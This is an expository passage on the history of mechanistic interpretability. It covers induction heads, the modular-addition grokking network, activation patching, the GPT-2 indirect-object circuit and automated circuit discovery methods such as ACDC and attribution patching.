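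Sparse autoencoders can be used to compare features that single neurons do not represent cleanly. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that Lan and colleagues used them to find significant alignment between the features of different language models. However, sparse autoencoders do not always find the same features even in one model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes two sparse autoencoders that were trained on the same layer of the language model Gemma 3 4B and differed only in their random starting weights. Only 4.81 per cent of the features in one had a close counterpart in the other. The rate was 83.4 per cent for features that nearly coincided with a single neuron and only 1.2 per cent for all the others. A feature may therefore seem to be missing from a second model because the method failed to find it, so researchers need to repeat the analysis on the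 first model before they count the absence as evidence against universality.

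## Small transformers read from their weights, 2021 to 2023

In 2021 Chris Olah and a new group of colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried to do for language models what the Circuits project had done for InceptionV1. They published the results in a series called the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which describes the work as building heavily on the original Circuits thread. Most language models are transformers, and neurons are only one of a transformer's main components. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) began with tiny transformers that had no neurons, because they had found neurons the hardest part to read.

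### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Inside a transformer, each position in the text has its own list of numbers. The list starts as the token's embedding, which the model learned in training, and every layer adds its output to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts it into scores for the next token.

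A transformer alternates between attention layers and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Attention layers consist of attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to later ones. MLP layers consist of neurons, which work on one position at a time. A transformer needs attention heads to predict what follows the second "Mr" in a story about Mr Dursley, because only they can copy the name from an earlier sentence.

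Because layers only add to the residual stream, researchers can find the direct connection between any two layers by multiplying the earlier layer's output weights by the later layer's input weights. The Circuits researchers had used a similar shortcut in InceptionV1, but they had to ignore a ReLU between the layers, which the direct path through a transformer doesn't have.

The residual stream itself is hard to interpret, though. Rotating it and adjusting all the matrices that read from it or write to it to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is little reason to expect its individual dimensions to mean anything. It also carries the outputs of far more neurons than it has dimensions, about 100 times as many halfway through a 50-layer transformer.

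Elhage and colleagues struggled to form hypotheses about most MLP neurons, which should have been easier to interpret because their nonlinear functions encourage features to line up with individual neurons. The exceptions were neurons about 5 per cent of the way through a model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. The researchers suspected that superposition was the cause of the difficulty. They were making much faster progress with attention heads, so they studied models with only attention layers, and no more than two of them. This was a drastic simplification, since MLP layers hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

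### Where a head attends and what it copies

At each position i, an attention head gives a weight to every position j up to and including i. The weights add up to 1. The head then adds together a transformed version of what it finds at those positions, in proportion to the weights:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

A(i, j) = softmax of the scores over all j

output at i = sum over j of A(i, j) × W_O W_V xⱼ

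Here xᵢ is the residual stream at position i. Programmers usually treat the four W's as separate matrices that produce a "query" (W_Q), a "key" (W_K), a "value" (W_V) and an output (W_O). Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the matrices always act in pairs. The product W_QᵀW_K, which they named the QK circuit, determines where the head attends, and W_O W_V, the OV circuit, determines what it copies from there.

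In a model with one attention layer, the head reads nothing but token embeddings. Multiplying by the embedding matrix W_E and the final matrix W_U therefore expresses both circuits in terms of tokens:

where to attend: W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E

what to copy: W_U W_O W_V W_E

Each product is a table with a row and a column for every token. For example, one entry in the first table shows how strongly "in" attends to an earlier "keep", and one in the second shows how much attending to "keep" raises the score of "mind". Because each entry relates two tokens, researchers can read it without first working out what any neuron responds to, a step needed for the weights between InceptionV1's neurons.

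The model's output is then a sum of terms. One term predicts the next token from the current one alone, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every head adds a term that links an earlier token, the current one and the next. Elhage and colleagues found that much of what the heads did was copying, in which an earlier token raises its own chance of appearing again.

The two tables also explain some odd mistakes. Suppose "in" and "at" each give "keep" an attention weight of 0.5, and full attention to "keep" would add 4 to the scores of both "mind" and "bay". The head then adds 2 to both scores after either word, which helps predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" but also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. These mistakes are unavoidable because what the head copies from "keep" doesn't depend on the current token.

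With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so the researchers summarized the tables using eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue of the copying table means, roughly, that a group of tokens raises its own scores, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads in one model were mostly copying. But positive eigenvalues do not guarantee that every token raises its own score. A two-token table with rows (−1, 3) and (−2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, although the first token lowers its own score. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Olah explained that the researchers had relied on eigenvalues because they could not yet extract features from superposition.

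Elhage and colleagues asked whether they fully understood the one-layer model, and compared their understanding to knowing how to query a large database. Nothing about the algorithm remained mysterious to them, but the model contained far too much for anyone to hold in their head. The comparison seems fair, and it shows that readable weights don't guarantee a short explanation.

### How two heads make an induction head

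Heads in a second attention layer also read what the first layer's heads have written. An earlier head can influence a later head's queries or keys, which changes where the later head attends, or its values, which changes what it copies. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" found that, in the two-layer model it studied closely, the most important influence was on the keys, and that this mainly produced induction heads.

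An induction head continues patterns that have already occurred in the text. Take the sequence "red cat sat red", where the likely continuation is "cat":

1. A first-layer head attends from each token to the one before it and writes down what it was. The position of "cat" now contains the information "after red".
2. At the second "red", the induction head's query matches keys that contain "after red".
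3. The head therefore attends mostly to "cat" and raises the score of "cat" as the next token.

If a match scores 4 and everything else scores 0, the numbers are:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | red | cat | sat | red |
| Written by the first-layer head | nothing | after red | after cat | after sat |
| Score for the query at position 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 2% | 95% | 2% | 2% |

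If full attention to a token adds 5 to its score, the head adds about 4.7 to "cat", 0.2 to "red" and 0.1 to "sat". A one-layer model can't do this, because its key for "cat" would depend only on "cat", not on what came before it.

The mechanism doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it should work on nonsense. Elhage and colleagues tested it on random tokens repeated three times, and the heads attended where the theory predicted. The weights also fit the theory, since the eigenvalues for both matching and copying were strongly positive in every induction head. The researchers had selected these heads because their keys drew heavily on the first layer, but this alone would not have guaranteed positive eigenvalues.

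They later found a bug in the code behind one diagram. The basic mechanism still held, but the corrected diagram showed more interaction between heads than they had reported. Two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Whether induction heads explain learning from context

Language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because they have more context to use. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most of this improvement, even in large models. They studied 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. They could not read the weights of the larger ones in the same way, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. When a sequence of random tokens repeats, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one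 last time, and raises that token's score as the next prediction.

They measured learning from context by comparing the model's loss at the 50th token with its loss at the 500th. Early in training, the difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. At 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same short period. One-layer models, which can't form them, showed no such jump.

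The evidence gets weaker as the models get larger:

| Evidence | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and the jump appear together | correlational | correlational, from about 15 snapshots |
| Changing the design so that the heads form more easily | interventional | not done |
| Removing heads from the trained model | causal | not done |
| Explaining the heads from their weights | done for attention-only models | not done |
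| Finding induction heads with more abstract abilities | not reported | a few examples |

The best evidence comes from removing the induction heads. In small attention-only models, this eliminated almost all of the improvement from context. In small models with MLP layers, the heads clearly contributed, but Olsson and colleagues were less sure that they contributed most of the improvement, since neurons and heads can also produce it together.

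"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes a modified transformer in which each head can mix a position's key with the key of the position before it. This gives a single layer the one-token shift that an induction head needs. With this change, one-layer models showed the sudden jump in in-context learning during training, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. This makes it much less likely that induction heads and the jump coincided by chance in small models.

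For large models, the case rests mostly on timing. The researchers saved snapshots of these models only when the number of training steps had doubled, so any changes between two snapshots would appear simultaneous. They acknowledged that models might learn to combine heads in many ways at that point, and that induction might be only one of them. In the largest model, they also found single heads that both continued repeated text and did something more abstract. One helped to translate between English, French and German. Another, given lines such as "purple frog: 2", put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. These heads show that induction can extend beyond literal copying, but a few examples don't show how much of the model's ability depends on it.

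After the jump, the measure was about the same for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, even though large models are far better at learning a new task from a few examples. Induction heads may therefore explain much less about that ability than about the measure.

Defining induction heads by behaviour can group together heads that work differently inside. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of induction heads with a different mechanism, which find the earlier copy of the current token and then shift its position forward by one.

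### A network that adds by rotating

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer that included the neurons earlier work had left out. They trained it on a task as exact as the symmetry task of 1986: adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and giving the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, which leaves 37.

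The network was a transformer with one attention layer of four heads, one MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons and a residual stream of 128 numbers. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible input pairs for 40,000 passes. They used strong weight decay, the gradual shrinking of weights that Hinton had applied to his family-tree network. The network soon got every training example right but still failed on new pairs. After around 10,000 passes, it became almost perfect on new pairs too. Researchers call this kind of delayed improvement grokking.

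Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding angles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The algorithm is:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum:
   - cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   - sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
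3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. The network adds up these cosines over several frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

Step 3 needs only fixed weights, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each c. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which happens only when c is the correct answer.

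The same method works modulo 7, where 3 + 5 = 8 leaves 1. With k = 1, each step around the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 3 becomes the cosine and sine (−0.901, 0.434), and 5 becomes (−0.223, −0.975). Step 2 gives:

- cosine: (−0.901 × −0.223) − (0.434 × −0.975) = 0.624
- sine: (0.434 × −0.223) + (−0.901 × −0.975) = 0.782

These are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, the position of the number 1. The scores for all seven possible answers are:

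| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With either frequency alone, the right answer scores highest, but only 0.38 above the next best. Adding the two widens the gap to 1.60. Using several frequencies matters even more in the real network, because 113 numbers are packed around the circle. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one, but at k = 35 it scores −0.990. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

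### Tests of the algorithm

If this account is right, the weights from neurons to answers should contain just ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that these patterns reproduced the weights with an error of less than 0.55 per cent. When they measured the neurons' activity along the ten matching directions, the cosine or sine of a + b explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in each.

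They also found that, for 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of each neuron's activity. Each of these neurons affected the answers only through that same frequency.

The next step was to change the network and measure its loss on pairs it had not seen in training:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
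| Keep only the ten directions of neuron activity | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output | 0.00000007 |

Without the ten directions, the network did worse than if it had given every answer equal probability, which would produce a loss of about 4.73. Removing everything else slightly improved its performance, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. This is unusually strong evidence because the account's predictions about what should and should not matter came before the test.

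The account is least complete in step 2. An attention head can multiply two quantities because its attention weight multiplies whatever it copies. Two of the four heads produced products of sines and cosines this way, while the other two mainly amplified the embeddings. Nanda and colleagues fitted formulas to the neurons' activity rather than deriving them from the incoming weights, so the formulas describe what most of the neurons compute but not how a layer of ReLUs computes it.

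Knowing the algorithm also let them follow its development during training. They measured the network's performance with only the five frequencies, and its performance on the training examples without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised examples without using the frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually came to depend on them, although its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. That accuracy improved suddenly only afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised solution, so the circuit formed well before tests of the network's outputs would have revealed it.

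The researchers needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track, and they could not use these measurements to predict when the improvement would come. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) adds that such measures describe training only at a high level and don't explain why it follows this course.

### A second algorithm for the same task

Four more networks, trained from different starting weights, used the same algorithm with different frequencies, three or four in each. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the Clock and showed that some transformers do modular addition with a different one, the Pizza.

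The Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. Modulo 7, the midpoints for 3 and 5, 0 and 1, 2 and 6, and 4 and 4 all lie on one line through the centre, and each of these pairs adds up to 1. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on.

Averaging is easier than multiplying, but it works less well for two numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where the lines are hard to tell apart. The midpoint of 2 and 6, for example, is only 0.22 of the way from the centre to the edge. A Pizza network should therefore be less confident about such pairs at that frequency, while a Clock network should be equally confident about all pairs. Researchers can use this difference to distinguish the two algorithms, but they can't use a circular embedding,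 because both algorithms have one.

Small changes in a network's width or attention strength could switch it abruptly from one algorithm to the other. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm at once, and some used more complicated solutions, even though the task is one of the simplest anyone has studied.

According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both algorithms carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact theorem, for example, a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine its remainder after division by 15. In one Pizza network working modulo 59, a group of neurons responded to roughly every fourth number, which narrowed down the answer. Other groups used different spacings, and together the groups picked out one answer. Whether two networks use "the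 same algorithm" therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. The shared description covers more networks, but it omits the difference between averaging and multiplying that Zhong and colleagues had found.

Researchers have also found periodic features well outside the original set-up. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) found them in a network that adds four numbers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found them in an image generator that receives the numbers as pictures and again combines the features through trigonometric identities.

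### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of things with a rule for combining any two of them that meets a few conditions, such as that every combination can be undone. Another group is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, which are combined by doing one rearrangement after another. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) trained networks on several groups and proposed a general version of the rotation algorithm.

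Mathematicians can represent the members of a group as matrices, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two members. On this account, the network turns a and b into matrices, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each possible answer c. It then adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The total is highest when c is correct, because the product is then the identity matrix, which has 1s all along its diagonal. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the diagonal adds up to 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the score from step 3.

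Most groups have several such representations, and networks with different starting weights learned different ones. Chughtai and colleagues took this as mixed evidence for universality, because the networks all learned circuits from a common family, but which circuits each network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) then gave a different account of networks trained on the same rearrangement task. It describes neurons whose inputs were nearly constant within each of six blocks of 20 rearrangements, called cosets. Such a neuron registers which block a rearrangement belongs to, and the network can combine this partial information from many neurons to find the answer without matrix multiplication.

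Both readings can fit the same weights. Any pattern that is constant on each of these six blocks is a constant plus a component from a single representation of the group. Finding that a neuron's weights match one representation therefore doesn't show that the network multiplies matrices. The ablations in the modular addition study were convincing partly because they tested the steps of the algorithm, and even there the least certain step turned out to be the one that varied between networks.

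### What changed from the image circuits

As in the image work, these researchers chose small cases, tried to explain everything in them, and took their explanations from weights wherever they could. But the curve detectors were a small part of a large, useful network, whereas the transformers were toy models that researchers tried to explain completely. Critics could ask whether the rest of InceptionV1 was as understandable as its curve detectors, and whether larger transformers worked like the toy ones.

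The units of analysis also changed. Elhage and colleagues explained models in terms of heads and tokens, and compared attention to a convolution in which heads take the place of relative positions. In the modular addition network, most neurons could be described individually, but the important quantities were ten directions, each spread over many neurons. The tests also became stricter. Cammarata's handmade curve detectors had to respond like the originals, while Nanda and colleagues put their formulas into the trained network and measured how much worse it performed.

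*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) concluded that circuits found in small language models can be informative about larger models and longer training, though it looked at fairly simple tasks. A more serious difficulty than scale is that attention heads may not be the right units either. In 2025 Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported significant evidence of superposition in attention, so a single function may be spread across several heads.

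## From hand analysis to causal tests and automatic search

Elhage and colleagues explained toy transformers by multiplying their weights together, but this does not work well for GPT-2 small, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-2 family. GPT-2 small has twelve layers of twelve attention heads. At every layer, information can pass through one of the heads or skip them all, so there are 13¹², or about 23 trillion, routes from input to output, even without counting neurons. Later heads also read a mixture of what all earlier layers have written, so a table of tokens no longer describes what they respond to. Perfectly understanding the weights would also reveal only what each head can do, and not which heads matter for a particular sentence.

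Researchers therefore studied one behaviour at a time, changing activations inside the model and checking whether the behaviour persisted. Image models have the same problem of scale. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) call manual analysis of weights and activations impractical for large image models.

### Activation patching

Causal mediation analysis comes from medicine. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their illness. The analysis separates the drug's direct effect on the illness from its indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as mediators in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*.

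Their main example was the prompt "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. For any component, they could then measure two effects:

- **Direct effect:** change "nurse" to "man", but hold the component at the value it had for "nurse".
- **Indirect effect:** keep "nurse", but give the component the value it would have had for "man".

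A researcher can run the same model on two sentences and compare the results, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug. In a related test on pronouns, Vig and colleagues found that changing ten of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them.

Measuring the indirect effect is a form of activation patching, which became the standard causal test for language models. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure roughly like this:

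1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for the other components.

A common measure is the logit difference, here the score of "Rome" minus the score of "Paris". Suppose it is 4 for the Colosseum prompt and −4 for the Louvre prompt. If patching one layer changes it from 4 to −2, that layer accounts for 6/8, or 75 per cent, of the gap between the two prompts.

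The second prompt determines which components the experiment can find. The Louvre prompt picks out those that deal with the landmark, while the Colosseum prompt in Italian would pick out those that track the language. Neither would reveal a component that only represents that the answer should be a place, because its activation would be the same in both runs.

Researchers can patch in two directions, and using only one can miss important components. Putting activations from the altered prompt into the original run ("noising") shows which components are necessary for the answer. The reverse ("denoising") shows which are enough to restore it. If a behaviour needs both A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either A or B is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one doesn't break it.

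### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used these methods to explain how GPT-2 small continues prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. On 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3 per cent of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the indirect object about 35 times as probable as the subject.

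The researchers worked backwards from the output. To find the heads that directly affected the names' scores, they replaced each head's output with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change reach only the final scores. Next they looked for the heads that influenced those heads, and so on. They called this method path patching because it changes what one component sends along a particular route and leaves the other routes unchanged.

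They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class of head | Active at | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went" | records that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token | second "John" | attends to the first "John" and signals where it is |
| Induction | second "John" | attends to "went" and provides a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | final "to" | reads the signal and steers the name movers away from "John" |
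| Name mover | final "to" | attends to "Mary" and raises its score |
| Negative name mover | final "to" | attends to names and lowers their scores |
| Backup name mover | final "to" | takes over if the name movers are removed |

The model finds the name that occurs twice, rules it out and outputs the other one. (The "S" stands for subject.) The negative heads make the right answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues speculated that they keep the model from being too confident.

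The researchers still drew some of their evidence from weights. To check that the name movers copy names in general, they passed names through these heads' output weights. The same name came out among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. In repeated text, induction heads raise the score of the token that followed last time, but here, surprisingly, other heads use their output as a pointer to the first "John". What a head does in one setting therefore only partly predicts what it does in another.

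The explanation also suggested a way to fool the model. If the model works by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. Adding "Mary had a good day" in the middle made the model prefer the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. With an extra sentence about John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit, but the explanation still correctly predicted the model's behaviour on sentences unlike the ones they had studied.

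### Three tests for a circuit

Wang and colleagues also proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference, and let ∖ mean "without". To compute F(C), they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names.

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit alone should do about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
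- **Completeness:** the two should stay alike when damaged, so |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit.
- **Minimality:** every head v should matter, so there should be some set K for which removing v as well as K changes F(C) substantially.

A toy case shows why faithfulness is not enough. Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, and either one alone produces a logit difference of 3. A circuit containing only A is faithful, but it is incomplete, because removing A from both the model and the circuit leaves the model's score at 3 and drops the circuit's to 0. The circuit with both heads is complete. It is also minimal, even though removing A alone changes nothing, because removing A after B lowers the score from 3 to 0.

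The real circuit got mixed results. It reached 87 per cent of the model's logit difference, and for every head there was some set K such that removing the head after K changed the result by at least 1 per cent of the original difference. The circuit looked complete when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst set, the gap between model and circuit rose to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. They had also left the MLP layers intact. Removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of those later layers together destroyed the model's ability to do the task.

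The new tests connect components to the model's output, which the seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors largely did not. They also include a serious attempt to find cases where the explanation fails. But they cover one behaviour on 15 sentence templates, whereas the curve researchers studied how a neuron behaved across all kinds of photographs. The faithfulness test keeps the original heads with all their weights, so it shows only that those heads are nearly sufficient. Cammarata's handmade curve detectors tested whether the researchers understood the mechanism well enough to rebuild it. Nobody built replacement name movers by hand. I would rather have both kinds of evidence than choose between them, but few circuits have both.

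### Why the scores are hard to compare

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-examined the circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and found that its score depended heavily on how they measured it. They varied three choices: whether to replace whole heads or only the connections between them, whether the replacement activations were averages or came from one other sentence, and whether to keep the circuit's heads active everywhere or only at the specified words. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent and others below 0. The combination closest to the original hypothesis, with specific connections at specific words, had a median well above 100 per cent, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

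The score also depends on the order of averaging. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging the differences before dividing gives 1.75/2.05, or 85 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 and 500 per cent, which average 288 per cent. Miller and colleagues found that the percentages varied widely across real sentences, so a circuit can have a good average and still do badly on many of them.

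Some of this sensitivity arises because it is unclear what the circuit should explain. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything the head contributes, including any information that the next word should be a name. Replacing the output with an average over similar sentences keeps that information and removes only the information about which name it is. Zeroing therefore tests a larger task. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that earlier work, including *Curve Circuits*, used zeros. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found many variants of patching and little consensus about which to use.

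The size of the circuit found for a task also depends on the faithfulness score the researcher sets as a target. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that, for the same name task, a standard model needed 1,000 connections to reach 85 per cent faithfulness, 4,000 to reach 90 per cent and 16,000 to reach 95 per cent. An adversarially trained model needed only 2,000 to reach 95 per cent.

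### Components that compensate

Backup heads can make a component seem less important than it is when researchers remove it. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. They suspected that dropout, which silences random units during training, had encouraged this redundancy.

Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it. When they disabled one attention layer, a later one contributed more to the answer. Some later MLP layers that normally lowered the leading answer's score also lowered it less. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a recovery of about 70 per cent of the lost effect. The remaining effect is large enough to detect, but it makes an important component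 look minor.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that when a head is removed, other components compensate. This happened in models of several families and sizes, on ordinary training text. The compensation varied greatly between prompts and sometimes more than made up for the loss. One cause is that a transformer divides the residual stream by its overall size before producing its scores. If the other components contribute 6 to an answer and the size is 10, their share after rescaling is 0.6. If removing a head shrinks the size to 8, their share rises to 0.75, even though their own outputs haven't changed. Some of what looks like a backup system may therefore be a side effect of this rescaling.

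### Searching for circuits automatically

Conmy and colleagues noticed that most circuit studies followed the same routine. Researchers chose a behaviour and a set of prompts, decided what to count as a component, and then patched components one after another until only the important ones remained. The last step took the most work, so they automated it with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery):

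1. Start with every connection in the model.
2. Go to the output and consider each connection into it in turn.
3. Replace what that connection carries with its value from an altered prompt.
4. Measure how much further the predictions move from those of the full model, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
5. If the increase is below a threshold, remove the connection for good. Otherwise keep it.
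6. Move back to the earlier components and repeat.

With a threshold of 0.1, ACDC removes a connection if its removal adds 0.02 to the divergence, but keeps it if its removal adds 0.3. However, ACDC can wrongly remove redundant connections. If two connections carry the same information, removing the first doesn't increase the divergence, but then removing the second increases it a lot. ACDC therefore drops the one it tests first and keeps the other, so its circuit would fail a completeness test.

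In one task, GPT-2 small has to continue prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections on this task. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five types of component in their circuit. ACDC did less well on the name task, where it tended to miss the negative name movers, because removing a head that works against the right answer can improve the score. Its results also changed considerably with the choice of threshold, measure and altered prompts.

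ACDC needs a separate run of the model for each connection, which is slow. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the effects at once from the gradient, which gives how fast the output measure changes as an activation changes:

estimated effect = (altered activation − original activation) × gradient

If an activation would fall from 2 to 0.5 and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is −1.5 × 0.4 = −0.6. The method needs two forward runs, one for each prompt, and one backward run for the gradients, however many connections there are.

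The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly. Suppose a ReLU neuron's total input is 3 and would fall to −2. Its gradient is 1, so the estimated change is −5, but its output can fall only from 3 to 0. If the input instead starts at −2 and would rise to 3, the gradient is 0, so the estimated change is 0, but the output rises by 3. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two kinds of failure that cause attribution patching to miss important components, and modified the method to address them.

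In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the shortcut to connections. Averaged over three tasks, it matched human-found circuits better than ACDC did. This is surprising because, on the task where they checked, its estimates agreed poorly with real patching (R² = 0.27). A rough ranking may be enough to separate important connections from unimportant ones. The human-found circuits may also be a poor standard, as both teams acknowledged. Syed and colleagues recommend using the fast method first and then running ACDC on what remains.

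Neither method explains what it finds. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), a study of the name task in a different kind of language model, describes this as the major downside of automatic search. A researcher with a list of 68 connections knows where to look, but still has to work out that one head copies names and another suppresses them.

### Automatic circuits in image networks

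Researchers have since applied these methods to image networks, where circuit research began. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) adapted ACDC to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. A photograph has no equivalent of a single name that can easily be changed in a sentence, so they used images in which software had cut out the object and filled the gap with plausible background. Patching between a photograph of a zebra and the same scene without it should identify the connections that carry information about the zebra.

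Their circuits were up to ten times smaller than those from earlier methods. They also looked for the connections behind typographic attacks on CLIP, in which text written on an object makes the model misclassify it, and could counter the attacks by suppressing activity along those connections. Żukowska and colleagues describe earlier image circuits as showing which neurons matter but not how information flows between them. That seems an unfair description of *Curve Circuits*, which was largely about connections, although it traced them by hand for one small family of neurons.

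Kwon and colleagues automated something closer to the original approach. Their method starts from a neuron that responds strongly to a given image. It links this neuron to one in the next layer if silencing the first substantially reduces the second's activation and the two share enough of the images that activate them most. It then repeats the process from each newly linked neuron. Requiring shared images keeps the circuits easy to interpret, but it could exclude real connections in which a neuron combines unlike parts, as a car detector does with wheels and windows.

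An automatic search can also return a different circuit if someone swaps a few of the examples. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this by running any search method many times, each time on a random subset of the examples. A component that nearly always appears goes in, one that nearly always fails to appear stays out, and the method abstains on the rest. If p is the probability of dropping each example and τ is the share of votes required, the decisions provably stay the same, with a chosen level of confidence, after up to r changes to the examples:

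r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

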